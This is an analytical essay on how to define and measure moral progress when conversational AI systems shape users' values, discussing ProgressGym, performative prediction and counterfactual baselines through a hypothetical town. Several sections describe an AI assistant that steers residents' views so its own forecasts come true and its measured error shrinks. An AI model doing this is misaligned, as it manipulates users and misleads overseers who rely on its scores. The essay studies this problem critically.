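# Defining moral progress when an AI system helps to shape it

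## What moral progress is, and what it takes to measure it

Moral progress is improvement in what people believe about right and wrong, or in how they treat one another and other creatures. The standard example is the abolition of slavery. People once bought and sold other people with a clear conscience, but the most extreme forms of slavery have become far rarer worldwide since Britain's abolition. A more recent example is the turn against corporal punishment of children. Parents and teachers who beat a child were once considered responsible adults, but now they face disapproval and, in some countries, prosecution.

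Most writing on moral progress is about past changes that people brought about among themselves. But very many people now take personal and moral questions to conversational AI systems, and such a system may change its users' moral views as well as learn them. Judging whether a change was progress, and whether the system deserves credit or blame for it, requires comparing the new views with something, and the right comparison is hard to find.

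Every claim of moral progress has a descriptive part, that a change took place, and a normative part, that the new state of affairs is morally better, other things being equal (Buchanan and Powell, *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, 2018). A survey can establish that fewer parents hit their children, but not that this is an improvement. A father who thinks children need physical punishment to turn out well can accept every figure in the survey and still deny that there was any progress.

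The philosopher Federico Bina draws the same distinction, using "moral change" as a descriptive term and "moral progress" as an evaluative one. He considers the minimal definition of progress, a later state of affairs that is better than an earlier one, too vague to use until somebody says what "better" means. He thinks a theory of moral progress needs a standard for judging changes, an account of value that justifies the standard, tools for checking whether a change meets it, and a realistic explanation of how moral views change. For corporal punishment, the standard might be children's welfare, and the tools might be injury records and interviews. An AI system that talks to parents affects the explanation first, because it becomes one of the causes that the explanation has to include.

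Moral progress can be defined without an endpoint. Buchanan and Powell do so by treating it as improvement on the status quo. *Bounded Morality* (2026), a computational account, instead equates it with better performance on a fixed moral objective and leaves open which objective that should be. Buchanan and Powell also keep their judgements local. Calling the decline of slavery progress does not imply that the whole world is better than it was, because losses elsewhere may offset the gain and there may be no common scale for weighing them.

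### The broad and the narrow sense

Philosophers disagree about which improvements count as moral progress. *Moral progress*, a survey of the debate by Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021), defines it in the broad sense as "any kind of morally desirable change". This includes a father learning patience and a worldwide fall in murder. In the narrow sense, only some desirable changes count, usually those that people bring about by using or improving their moral capacities, such as moral reasoning and moral motivation. If a country improves because its tyrant dies of cancer, that improvement is not moral progress in the narrow sense.

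Real cases are less clear than that of the tyrant. Homicide rates in Europe have fallen roughly fiftyfold over five and a half centuries. One well-known explanation is that states imposed order and markets rewarded people for dealing peacefully with strangers, so killing declined before anyone thought worse of it. In 212 the emperor Caracalla extended Roman citizenship to free adult men throughout Rome's territories, and some historians suspect he did it to gain taxes and soldiers. Buchanan and Powell are willing to call a self-interested reform like Caracalla's moral progress, but they reserve "moral progress in the robust sense" for changes in which moral capacities played a significant part. They don't count a disease dying out through a natural accident as moral progress in either sense. They add that many people have since internalized the norm against killing, so the later history of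 homicide does fit the robust sense.

The distinction matters for AI because a system could improve people's behaviour without prompting them to think. Suppose an assistant quietly stops mentioning smacking when parents ask about discipline, and parents smack less without ever having considered why. If less smacking is better, that is progress in the broad sense, but it is doubtful whether it is progress in the narrow one. Tiribelli (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Moral Progress*, adopts the narrow sense for this reason. She is concerned with algorithms that select which ideas and people a person meets, and so shape the conditions under which people reason morally together. Her evidence comes largely from work on filter bubbles and echo chambers, and it is unclear how far it applies to a conversation with an assistant.

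Bina complains that defenders of the narrow sense offer little justification for it beyond its intuitive appeal. The broad sense is the better starting point for changes that involve AI, because it leaves open how much the way a change happens should count. That question is one of the main things in dispute, and the narrow sense settles it by definition.

### Noise and drift

People sometimes answer the same moral question differently even though their views have hardly changed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled to prevent recognition.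 The 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, spread over no more than two weeks, changed their answer to an identical scenario about 6–20% of the time on average, and did so more often when the choice was hard.

Some participants' choices changed because they had simplified how they decided and now weighed fewer features. Others wavered seemingly at random, as people do when they are tired or inattentive. Keswani and colleagues want AI systems to follow "legitimate" changes, such as those that come from reflection, and ignore arbitrary ones, but they concede that we can learn little from a record of choices about how or why somebody changed.

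Noise, the random wavering in people's answers, makes a survey less accurate but does not create a trend. Suppose 70% of a population hold a view, and one answer in ten contradicts the person's settled opinion. The survey will show 66% support, with 63 points from people who hold the view and 3 from opponents who slip. It will show 66% again next year. Drift is a real and lasting change in people's views that makes them neither better nor worse, as when a custom goes out of fashion or one generation replaces another with different habits. Better surveys will separate noise from real change, but separating drift from progress takes a judgement about which views are better.

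### Paths, recorded and unseen

A population's *value trajectory* is the course its moral views take over time. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made this measurable in *ProgressGym*. They trained language models on texts from each of nine centuries, asked every model moral questions and turned the answers into scores on 19 dimensions. Each century's scores define a point, and the points in chronological order trace the trajectory.

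A *tracking system* is an AI system meant to follow, anticipate or adapt to such changes. Scoring one requires a *reference path*, a trajectory to compare with the system's performance or with the change it took part in. Qiu and colleagues use recorded human history. Once a system talks to the people it follows, the *no-AI path* also matters. This is the trajectory the population would have taken without the system. For the centuries before AI, the recorded path and the no-AI path are the same. They diverge when the system begins to influence people.

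A short conversation with a chatbot may be enough to start a lasting change in a person's moral values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate the immorality of various acts on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to shift their rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral matters. When the persuading chatbot argued for a stricter judgment, average ratings rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and were 4.67 two weeks later. When it argued for a more lenient one, they fell from 7.49 to 7.10 and were 6.97 two weeks later. After the neutral conversations, they stayed at about 5.4.

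The chatbot argued for lower ratings when people started above the midpoint and for higher ratings when they started below it. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway when people are asked again, so this drift could explain some of the apparent effect. The average for the neutral conversations could hide it, because movements up and down could cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses excluded this explanation. The participants were few and young, and the chatbot was instructed to persuade, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to everyday use. Without the neutral conversations, nobody could tell how much of the movement was due to the chatbot, and a whole society that uses the same assistant has no such comparison.

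### One town, three questions

In a hypothetical town, most residents consult an AI assistant. At first, 70% of them think that adult children must house their ageing parents. Ten years later, 40% do.

The *evaluation question* is whether the later views are better than the earlier ones. It compares the town with itself at two dates, and surveys can record both. The surveys measure the size of the fall, 30 points, but not whether it was an improvement. One resident will see the loss of a duty that held families together, while another will be glad, thinking of the daughters who gave up their work to nurse a parent.

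The *attribution question* is whether the assistant made people's views better or worse than they would otherwise have been. Answering it requires an estimate of what would have happened in the town without the assistant, which nobody can observe. The World Bank's *Research design for impact evaluation* defines a counterfactual as a statistical description of what would have happened in an alternative scenario, and the effect of an intervention on someone as the difference between the outcomes with it and without it. The same survey results, a fall from 70% to 40%, are therefore consistent with opposite effects. If the share would have fallen to 55% without the assistant, the assistant deepened the fall by 15 points. If the share would have fallen to 20%, perhaps because young people were moving away for work, the assistant reduced the fall by 20 points, perhaps by reminding them of their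 parents.

The *tracking question* is whether the assistant follows the residents' views accurately. If the assistant's estimate is 42% and the survey figure is 40%, it is off by two percentage points. Qiu and colleagues' PG-Follow task addresses this kind of question by scoring how closely the system's values match those of the model for each century. A system could score perfectly while the population became crueller. Qiu and colleagues define moral progress as societal improvement in moral beliefs and practices, yet they say that they assume nothing in advance about its direction, so a high PG-Follow score shows only that the system tracked values accurately.

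Only the attribution question is by definition about a counterfactual. Answering the tracking question requires the residents' actual views, and answering the evaluation question requires those views at two dates and a standard for judging them. Even the narrow sense of progress, in which the origin of a change matters, depends on a fact about the actual town, namely whether residents exercised their moral capacities, though that may be hard to find out.

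*A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh, 2022) draws a similar distinction between two accounts of harm. On the temporal account, harm means being worse off than before. On the more prominent counterfactual account, it means being worse off than one would have been otherwise. A patient whose illness advances slowly under treatment is worse off than last year but better off than she would have been without the drug. Likewise, the town could be morally worse than before but better than it would have been without the assistant. It could also have improved, but less than it would have without the assistant.

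| Share without the assistant (unseen) | What the assistant did | If the fall was an improvement | If the fall was a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | lowered the share by 15 points | it added to the improvement | it added to the loss |
| 20% | raised the share by 20 points | it held the improvement back | it softened the loss |

So a town can make moral progress while its assistant slows it, and an assistant can do good in a town whose views are getting worse. The table also assumes that if some fall was good, a larger one was better. That may not be true; perhaps the old duty was too strict at 70%, but its near-disappearance at 20% would leave frail parents alone. The unseen figure, whether 55% or 20%, gives only the size and direction of the assistant's effect, and we have to answer a moral question to decide whether that effect was good.

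People who classify real conversations also have to judge what kind of change took place and what produced it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in the everyday use of language models, includes a guide for deciding whether an AI has distorted a user's values. Under the guide, a user who reflects on the AI's perspective and comes to hold a new view as authentically their own has undergone genuine moral learning. The guide also excludes confusion about values that comes from family or therapy, because the distortion has to be attributable to the AI within that conversation.

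The record of how the town's moral views changed already includes the assistant's influence, so it cannot serve as an independent benchmark, as history can for a system that took no part in it. There are four proposed substitutes. The first is to estimate how the town's views would have developed without the assistant and compare the actual views with that estimate. The second is to ask residents whether they approve of their changed views after informed thought about those views and how they came to hold them. The third is to judge whether the influence was legitimate, which includes whether residents took an active, self-determining part in changing their minds. The fourth is to check that the town still holds a real variety of moral views, so that no single outlook becomes too dominant to revise. Some philosophers would use no substitute and judge the result directly by a moral standard,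 while pure proceduralists hold that the right procedure is enough by itself to make a change progress.

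## How history can score a tracking system, and why it cannot once the system takes part

One way to test whether an AI system can follow a society's moral views is to let it learn from the people of 1700, move it forward a century and compare its values with those of the people of 1800. Enough writing survives from those years to attempt the test with simulated people. The clearest example is ProgressGym, which Qiu and colleagues built from nine centuries of text. One of its tasks also lets the AI influence the simulated people, which helps to explain why the method works on the past but fails for a system in use.

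### Simulating the people of nine centuries

The texts date from 1221 to 2022 and include books, newspapers, laws and speeches. For each century, Qiu and colleagues trained two versions of Meta's language model Llama 3 on that century's writing. They then taught these 18 models to answer questions, using about 3,000 sample exchanges that contained no moral opinions or traces of any period. The models' answers can differ in expected ways. When asked about the relation between God and the king, the 13th-century model replies that God has authority over all creation, including the king. The 21st-century model replies that it depends on the cultural and religious context.

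Qiu and colleagues measured each model's morals with a questionnaire of 5,104 questions. In one question, a student has missed a graded assignment and can either accept this or blame a family tragedy and ask for another chance. A language model's answer can change with the phrasing, so they put each question in several wordings and worked out how likely the model was to give a particular answer. They added up these likelihoods within 19 dimensions, such as not deceiving others and loyalty to one's group. The 19 totals make up the value embedding of a model s, written φ(s).

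Two embeddings are compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the numbers in both lists are in the same proportions. It tends to be high even for quite different embeddings when the numbers are never negative, as likelihoods are. Suppose the only dimensions were honesty and loyalty, and one population scored 0.9 on honesty and 0.5 on loyalty while another scored the reverse. Their similarity would still be 0.85, even though their priorities are opposite.

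The simulated people are also rough copies of the real ones. Nearly all the documents are in English, and they come from people who could write and whose writing survived. Qiu and colleagues report that the models reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent. In some groups of dimensions, all nine centuries look much alike. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some basic parts of morality have been stable, but the similarity could also come from the modern model that all the simulations share.

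### Three scoring rules

In the rules below, ŝₙ is the recorded population of century n (the model trained on that century's texts), and θₙ is the AI after it has learned from that century. PG-Coevolve adds sₙ, a simulated population that the AI has influenced.

| Task | Compares | With | Score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PG-Follow | the AI | the recorded people of the same century | Σₙ cos(φ(ŝₙ), φ(θₙ)) | 8 |
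| PG-Predict | the AI | the recorded people of all centuries, giving later ones more weight | Σₙ Σₘ max(k ≥ m) cos(φ(ŝₖ), φ(θₙ)) | 45 |
| PG-Coevolve | the simulated people | the recorded people of all centuries, giving later ones more weight | Σₙ Σₘ max(k ≥ m) cos(φ(ŝₖ), φ(sₙ)) | 45 |

PG-Follow adds up how closely the AI matches each century. PG-Predict rewards it for anticipating later centuries. For each starting century, it takes the AI's best match among that century and all later ones, then adds up these best matches. Suppose there are three centuries and the AI's similarity to them is 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The best match is 0.9 from every starting point, so the total is 2.7. If the similarities were 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 instead, the total would be only 2.0, because a match with the first century counts from just one starting point.

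PG-Coevolve applies the same rule to the simulated people instead of the AI. In each century, the AI learns from the people's answers to the questionnaire. The people then train on the next recorded century's answers, to represent historical moral change, and then on the AI's answers, to represent its influence. Finally, the program compares the simulated people with every recorded century.

Accounts differ on whose answers the AI learns from. In the paper's pseudo-code, it learns from the recorded people, whom it cannot influence. In PKU-Alignment's *Judge*, a page of the project's code documentation, it questions the simulated people, and so learns from views it has already helped to change. Only that version has a full feedback loop. In both, the program scores the simulated people against the recorded ones, whose record the AI cannot alter. This works because there are two populations,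 one recorded and one simulated, whereas a real town has only one.

### The scores and what followed

Qiu and colleagues tried several ways of training the AI. "Lifelong" methods retrain it in each century on the views people hold at the time. "Extrapolative" methods project the trend in those views forward and train it on the projection. Of the four combinations that produced scores on PG-Coevolve, a straight-line projection scored lowest, at 36.5 out of 45, and a curved one scored highest, at 39.0. Two lifelong methods scored 36.7 and 38.6. Two other combinations have no score because they damaged the model so badly that it could no longer follow instructions.

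Qiu and colleagues call their results "merely exploratory and far from conclusive". The PG-Coevolve scores are also hard to interpret because the simulated people train on the next recorded century whatever the AI does, so they would score something even without an AI. The table of results includes no run without the AI, so we can't tell whether the AI helped or hindered, even from the score of 39.0. In a simulation, this attribution question is easy to answer by running the program again without the AI's step.

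There is little sign of later work on the benchmark. In *Moral Progress in AI to Prevent Premature Value Lock-in*, Qiu asked for money to improve it and perhaps to test whether conversations with AI can help real people make moral progress. The application received no funding, although Qiu wrote that the wider project would continue either way. When Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, checked the code in May 2025, the last change was from March. Experiments with real people would have been valuable, but they would have lacked the simulation's advantage, because nobody can rerun a person's year without the AI.

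### Why the method does not carry over

The case against scoring a deployed system in this way has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A score needs a reference path that the system cannot move.
2. The historical record is such a path for a system that took no part in it.
3. The record of a society that uses the system is not.
4. So scoring against the record does not carry over to a system in use.

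The reason for premise 1 is that a system that can change the reference it is scored against can score well without being accurate, just as a pupil who can rewrite the answer key can get full marks without learning anything. But the premise is too strict if it rules out any influence at all. A thermometer slightly changes the temperature of the water it measures, and people trust it anyway because the change is tiny. Whether the score is reliable depends on how far the system can move the reference compared with the errors the score is supposed to detect. If an assistant shifts opinion by a tenth of a percentage point and we are looking for errors of ten points, the record is accurate enough to score it.

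Premise 2 holds even though AI models have shaped how we read the record. Mistral-7B cleaned ProgressGym's texts and put old English into modern English, and GPT-4 helped to prepare the questions. This may have distorted the picture of the past, perhaps badly. But the system being tested cannot distort it in its own favour, which is all that independence requires, even if the standard is inaccurate.

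New writing already provides evidence for premise 3. ProgressGym's texts end in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so anyone who extends the collection will add some AI-written text. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) finds that, in large collections of text used to train language models, the estimated probability that a text is AI-written rises sharply in recent years. That doesn't prove that anyone's moral views have changed. But it would be rash to assume that those views are free of AI influence, because Teng and colleagues found that people's moral ratings were still different two weeks after a short conversation with a persuasive chatbot.

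Qiu and colleagues hope that extrapolation can avoid the problem. They say that an extrapolative system bases its conversations on predictions of what people's values "would have been without its intervention". This is true only if the earlier views used for the prediction are free of the system's influence. Suppose that support for a moral rule is at 70% when an assistant arrives, and would fall by five points a year without it. The assistant doubles the fall, so after one year support is at 60% instead of 65%. A straight-line projection for the following year gives 50%, because it treats the assistant's influence as part of the historical trend. Without the assistant, support would have been 60% that year.

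A survey can still show whether the assistant tracks people's views, but a small error is no longer good evidence that the assistant understands how those views develop.

### Unobserved, without a stand-in, and without authority

People who complain that the reference path is missing may mean that nobody has observed it, which is true of every counterfactual. A patient who takes a drug never finds out how she would have felt without it, but doctors can still assess the drug by giving it to some patients and not to others, then comparing the two groups. If this were the only difficulty, an AI system would be no harder to assess than a drug.

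A more serious complaint is that if everybody in the town uses the assistant, no unaffected group is left to show what would have happened without it. A few people may refuse to use it, but they hear its arguments from their brothers and neighbours, and they were probably already unusual. How bad this is depends on how widely and quickly people take up the system. A country could preserve a comparison group by keeping the assistant out of some towns for a few years, but it could not create one after everybody had used the assistant for a decade.

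The third complaint would remain even if we knew the no-AI path exactly, since the absence of AI doesn't give a path moral authority. Suppose we learn that, without the assistant, 55% of the town would have kept the duty to house ageing parents, instead of 40%. The higher figure is not necessarily better. The town might have stayed at 55% only because nobody had told residents about good alternatives to family care.

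Recorded history has the same weakness. PG-Predict and PG-Coevolve give higher scores for resembling later centuries, which makes sense only if later views are generally better. Yet the Atlantic slave trade was far larger in the 18th century than in the 15th. Under these rules, a simulated population that closely resembled the 18th century would score higher than one that resembled the 15th century equally closely but didn't resemble any later century. Qiu and colleagues say they are neutral about direction, but they call this score a "measure of progress", and it rises with resemblance to later centuries.

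So the historical record was independent of the system, but it was never a moral authority. Once deployed, the system influences the record, which is then no longer independent. Better estimates and comparison groups may make up for some of that loss, but they are not a moral authority either.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The loss of independence can make a poor forecast look good. Suppose the assistant arrives in the town and forecasts that support for the duty will fall to 35%. Without the assistant, support would have fallen to 55%, so the forecast is wrong by 20 points. But the forecast influences the assistant's advice, which moves support three quarters of the way from 55% to 35%, so it ends up at 40%. The measured error is now 5 points instead of 20, even though the assistant understands the town no better.

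If b is the figure without the assistant, f is the forecast, and a is the fraction of the distance from b to f that people move, then the outcome is b + a(f − b), and the error is (1 − a) times what it would have been without the assistant. When a is three quarters, every forecast, careful or careless, looks four times as accurate. If people moved the whole way, every forecast would come true.

The problem is much older than AI. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In the 1950s Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that some forecasts can influence an outcome and still be correct. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought the question into machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative when it influences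 the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

Textbook machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues assume instead that a model with settings θ produces its own distribution of data, D(θ). They define the model's performative risk as its average error on that distribution:

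PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here Z is a case from the data and ℓ is the model's error on that case. A model is performatively optimal if no other settings give a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if retraining it on the data its use produces would leave it unchanged. Neither property guarantees the other.

Repeated retraining can bring forecasts into line with the outcomes they influence. Suppose the town's assistant learns from its mistake and next forecasts 40% support. If residents start each round at 55% and move three quarters of the way towards the new forecast, support settles at 43.75%. When the assistant forecasts that figure in the next round, support settles at about 46.6%, and over further rounds the forecasts gradually climb back to 55%. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that retraining leads to a stable model if the error measure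 is well behaved and predictions don't influence the data too strongly.

But they also assume that the same model produces the same data every time it is used. Moral views may not work like that, because people don't return to their old opinions each time the assistant is updated. If the first forecast persuaded residents, support starts the next round at 40%. The retrained assistant forecasts 40%, support stays there and the measured error is zero. Residents now hold the opinion that the first forecast wrongly attributed to them, so nothing in the new data would lead anyone to correct the mistake.

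A system that minimizes its error may even widen disagreement between groups. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same calculation applies to opinions. Suppose that 70% of the town's older residents and 30% of the younger ones would support the duty without the assistant, and that for every four points a forecast is above or below 50%, support moves one point further in the same direction. The forecasts with the lowest average squared error are then 90% for the old and 10% for the young, and actual support becomes 80% and 20%. These forecasts exaggerate the difference between the groups, but they also increase it, which lowers the error because a resident's answer is easier to predict when most of her group agrees. The average squared error is 0.170, compared with 0.179 for forecasts that match the actual shares exactly.

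A forecast that matches the outcome can also be worthless. Forecasters call a prediction calibrated if, among the cases to which they give a 40% chance, about 40% happen. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that calibrated predictions can always be found efficiently, however they influence events, but that they may explain none of the variation in what happens. Suppose an assistant predicts a 50% chance that each resident will support the duty, and makes this true by giving everyone equally strong arguments on both sides. Half of them end up supporting it, so the forecast is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone tell which residents will do so. A firmer assistant could have persuaded everybody and made no forecasting errors. Perdomo warns against an inference that someone who saw only the results might make, that a calibrated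 system was a great predictor and was not influencing people.

Influence can also make a useful forecast look bad. Suppose the assistant warns the town that frail parents will soon be left alone, and alarmed residents organize care for them. The warning proves false because people listened to it. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) says accuracy may be "a paradoxical notion" when predictions lead to actions that change the outcome. Scoring the assistant on accuracy alone would penalize this warning and reward the forecast that lowered support to 40%.

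### How much influence a system has

The size of this distortion depends on how much the system can change people. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposes a way to measure a firm's ability to cause change among participants in its algorithmic system, such as the users of a platform that recommends videos. A firm with little performative power can do no better than learn from current data, while a firm with a lot of it can profit from steering people.

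In their theoretical model, monopolies have the most performative power. Personalization increases it, while competition and alternatives outside the platform reduce it. A town where everyone relies on one personalized assistant is therefore close to the worst case. The town would be better off if people used several assistants that give different advice.

Hardt and colleagues also suggest how to measure performative power from outside the firm, using sudden jumps in how a platform displays content. Two items may be almost equally relevant, but one appears above the other and gets more clicks. The difference in clicks gives a lower bound on the firm's power over its users. This method seems harder to apply to moral views, which may change slowly over many conversations.

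The essay *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* applies the idea to human values. It argues that commercial systems will tend to simplify people's values, because simpler values are easier to predict and exploit. For instance, an assistant that orders food could make its predictions more accurate by narrowing its user's tastes until she always wants a burger and fries.

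A reply to the essay points out that most recommender systems are designed only to get the next click. Clickbait often does that well, but it may make people less predictable later. On this view, if people's tastes become more alike, that is often an accident. The reply argues that systems trained for long-term goals are more worrying, because they may learn to change people deliberately, even if the company means well. This disagreement matters for deciding how to prevent harmful influence, but less for scoring, because an accidental influence moves the reference path just as far as a deliberate one of the same size.

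### Printing presses and contraceptives

One might object that there never was a moral baseline free of technology. Printing helped to spread religious dissent, and contraception changed what people thought about sex and marriage. Johnson and Verdicchio (2024), in *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, argue more generally that technology and society shape each other, and that social values are always open to new interpretations. Respect for persons, for example, had no connection with medicine until the 1970s, when people began to interpret it as requiring doctors to get patients' informed consent before experimenting on them. Nobody thinks we must work out how morals would have developed without printing before we can call the abolition of slavery progress, so one might ask why AI should be different.

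Much of this is right. The no-AI path is not natural or pure. Many of ProgressGym's texts come from a collection of early printed books, so the printing press had already influenced the people it simulates. The example of slavery also shows that we can sometimes answer the evaluation question without knowing any counterfactual path.

A reference path can include the influence of technology, as long as it is independent of the system being scored. The people of 1700 were influenced by printing but not by today's AI systems, so their record can be used to score an AI system but not, in the same way, the printing press. A scholar in 1700 who wondered whether printing had improved European morals would also have faced the attribution question, and might have struggled to find a comparable country without printed books.

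The same system can now influence people's views, estimate them and learn from the result. An assistant that estimates its users' values and acts on the estimate can therefore reduce its own measured error by influencing them, as happened when the town moved to 40%. A printing press can spread persuasive writing, and the contraceptive pill changed sexual morals, but neither estimates what people believe, so neither can look more accurate by changing it.

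Opinion polls are a closer comparison. A poll measures opinion and may also sway it, since some voters like to back a winner. But a pollster usually publishes the same figure for everybody, and rivals can check it. An assistant can give each resident different advice in private, and it may never state a forecast. If it predicts that the town will abandon the old duty and therefore recommends care homes more readily, its advice could help make the forecast come true even if nobody else knows about it.

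Having an independent polling firm do the measuring would help. It could find out whether the assistant was misreading the residents, or whether they were telling it what they thought it wanted to hear. But the firm would still find that 40% of the residents support the duty, because that is what they now believe.

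## Judging the result directly by moral standards

Researchers can also find out whether the town has changed for the better without an opinion poll. Suppose they visit before the assistant arrives and again ten years later. On the first visit, 20% of frail parents go without daily help, and 30% of daughters of frail parents have given up paid work. On the second, the figures are 10% and 12%. If both are bad, the town has improved in both respects, and researchers don't need to know what would have happened without the assistant to conclude this.

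On the substantive view of progress, whether new views or practices are better depends on their content. *Trust the Process* (Sauer 2025) defends this view. When infant mortality falls from 40% to nearly zero, we call this progress because it is bad when children die young. Sauer thinks that a change for the better is still an improvement if it was forced, as when somebody gives up crystal meth only because others have locked him up. On this view, we can answer the evaluation question even when an AI system helped bring about the change. The no-AI path matters only for the attribution question, when we want to give the system credit or blame.

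Some philosophers judge moral progress by the process that leads to a change instead of by the result. Jaeggi (2025), in *Précis*, bases progress on problem-solving and learning from experience. Sauer objects that people can also learn to do terrible things more efficiently. Fuerstein (2025), in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, argues that even a theory of this kind needs a standard that doesn't depend on the process. For example, opponents of immigration also say that they have learned from experience, and people who deny that this is learning do so because they think the conclusion is wrong.

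### Where the standard comes from

Buchanan and Powell openly assume "a broadly liberal moral perspective" when they count it as progress that people have dropped needless moral prohibitions. Sauer shares their outlook but understands why readers who don't will be dissatisfied. If a resident thinks that children owe their parents a home, appealing to a liberal standard won't convince the resident that the town has improved.

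Fuerstein suspects that the idea of progress commits people to some liberal values, and so to unflattering judgements of other cultures. Sauer replies that some people will fall short of any standard, but that this doesn't give anyone the right to coerce them. Adults read better than second-graders, for example, but that doesn't entitle them to use force against the children.

Once somebody has supplied a standard, the comparison can be simple. *Bounded Morality* starts from a function M* that gives every course of action a moral value. A strategy ρ has a limited budget B for thinking, so it may choose a worse action than the best one available. Its regret in a situation ω is the difference in value:

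R(ω; ρ, B) = M*(best action in ω) − M*(action that ρ chooses in ω)

A new strategy ρ₂ is moral progress over an old one ρ₁ if its regret is lower on average, over the situations likely to arise:

E[R(ω; ρ₂, B)] < E[R(ω; ρ₁, B)]

In one example, the moderator of an online network can penalize two extremists alone, or also penalize the go-between who links them to moderate users. A moderator who looks only two steps ahead penalizes all three, because this quickly stops extreme views from spreading. But resentment then spreads through the go-between's contacts. In the long run the harsher policy scores −0.955 and the milder one −0.634, so the short-sighted moderator's regret is about 0.32. A moderator who looks ten steps ahead chooses the milder policy and has no regret, and this reduction in regret counts as progress.

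This calculation doesn't compare the result with a world without AI. But the definition takes the moral objective as given and known, so it doesn't cover an assistant that changes what people think the objective should be.

### Judges whom the system has influenced

Suppose that in the tenth year the town asks 100 residents whether the decline of the old duty was an improvement. They have been discussing their families with the assistant all that time. If it has persuaded them that a daughter's career matters more than her mother's wish to live with her, they will approve of the decline, but they would have disapproved if it had persuaded them of the opposite. The assistant can change the standard they judge by, so that standard is no longer independent.

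A defender of the substantive view can answer that the assistant has changed people's moral judgements but not morality itself. If it is bad to leave a frail man alone all day, it stays bad however many people come to think otherwise. That may well be right, but it doesn't help the town score the assistant, because the residents can rely only on their own judgement, which the assistant has changed.

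The influence may be hard to notice because a standard can keep the same wording while its meaning changes. In *Ethics from Within*, Kudina and Verbeek (2019) studied online discussions of Google Glass, spectacles with a camera and a small display, to see how people gave new meanings to privacy. The residents might likewise keep saying that nobody should neglect their parents, but come to think that a weekly video call is enough.

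### Would we approve of whatever history gave us?

A sceptic can raise a similar doubt without mentioning AI, using an argument that Sauer sets out in order to reject. Had we lived in a society that practised human sacrifice, we would have been as sure it was right as we are today that everyone has rights. Had we grown up among people who bound their daughters' feet, as many families in imperial China did, that would have made sense to us too. Since we would have been just as confident in those views, our confidence is no evidence that our present views are better, and we are in no position to judge other times and places.

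Sauer's first reply is that the direction of moral change is often not arbitrary. Evolutionary biology grew out of an older religious picture of nature as people found evidence against that picture and its predictions failed. For moral change, he suggests a test in the spirit of John Stuart Mill, asking people who have tried both ways of living which they prefer. He knows of no society that gave up slavery and later wanted it back. This is a little too strong, because in 1802 France restored slavery in colonies where it had abolished it eight years earlier. But people in Guadeloupe who had lived both as slaves and as free people fought against its return.

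Sauer also denies that past societies were unanimous. Anyone who says that the American South thought slavery was fine leaves out the slaves and the many other Southerners who wanted to abolish it. According to Sauer, usually only a small elite approved of such practices, so no past society had a united opinion that could cancel out ours.

Both replies are weaker when the same system changes a practice and advises the people who judge it. Suppose 100 residents have lived both with and without the old duty, and that experience alone would lead 60 to prefer the duty and 40 to prefer life without it. If the assistant argues against the duty and persuades half of the 60, then 70 people will prefer life without it. If it argues for the duty and persuades half of the 40, then 80 will prefer the duty. In each case, Mill's test gives the answer the assistant promotes. Sauer compares moral change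 to the case of a person who has tried crystal meth and warns somebody else against it. We trust that warning more than a recommendation from somebody who is still taking the drug.

Dissent may disappear too. Slave owners could ignore what their slaves thought, but they couldn't easily change it. An assistant talks to the lonely parent as well, and may convince her that she is lucky to be independent. Churches and ruling classes have also shaped customs and the people who judged those customs, but they failed to convince everybody, so Sauer's reply works in those cases. Whether it works for the town depends on how many residents the assistant has failed to convince.

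Sauer's replies hold up well for changes like the fall in infant mortality, as long as someone other than the AI assistant counts the deaths. People thought it was bad for children to die long before there were AI assistants, and an assistant's arguments can't change whether a child has died. The replies are least useful when people have to weigh one good against another, such as company for an old man against his daughter's career.

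### A panel chosen before the AI arrived

An obvious fix is to choose the judges in advance. The town could appoint 100 residents before the assistant arrives, keep them away from it and ask for their verdict ten years later. The town could also record the residents' views and have a language model judge on their behalf, much as ProgressGym's models stand in for people of past centuries. The assistant can't influence the verdict as long as the residents don't pick up its arguments from their neighbours.

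But this also protects the panel's mistakes. If the panel is representative, 70 of its members believe that adult children must house their parents, and they may condemn the change for that reason alone. A panel of parents and teachers chosen before opinion turned against corporal punishment would probably have called that shift a loss. Such a panel can judge whether the town has kept its old values, but it will judge progress poorly where those values were wrong.

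Asking the panel for general principles instead may help. People who disagree about the duty may still agree that frail people need company and that nobody should have to give up a job. But somebody will later have to decide what counts as company and how much of it would justify the loss of one job. The original members may repeat their old mistakes when they decide this, while a decision by other residents may again reflect the assistant's influence.

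Kenward and Sinclair (2021), in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, describe a similar dilemma for engineers choosing a machine's values. If engineers encode prevailing norms, people who rely on the machine will get those norms back as advice, which may keep bad norms in place. The same can happen in law, and Kenward and Sinclair give the example of English employment rules that were made for masters and servants and still apply, although they suit modern jobs badly. In their view, moral progress comes from minorities who persuade the majority, and people who leave moral decisions to a machine are harder to persuade.

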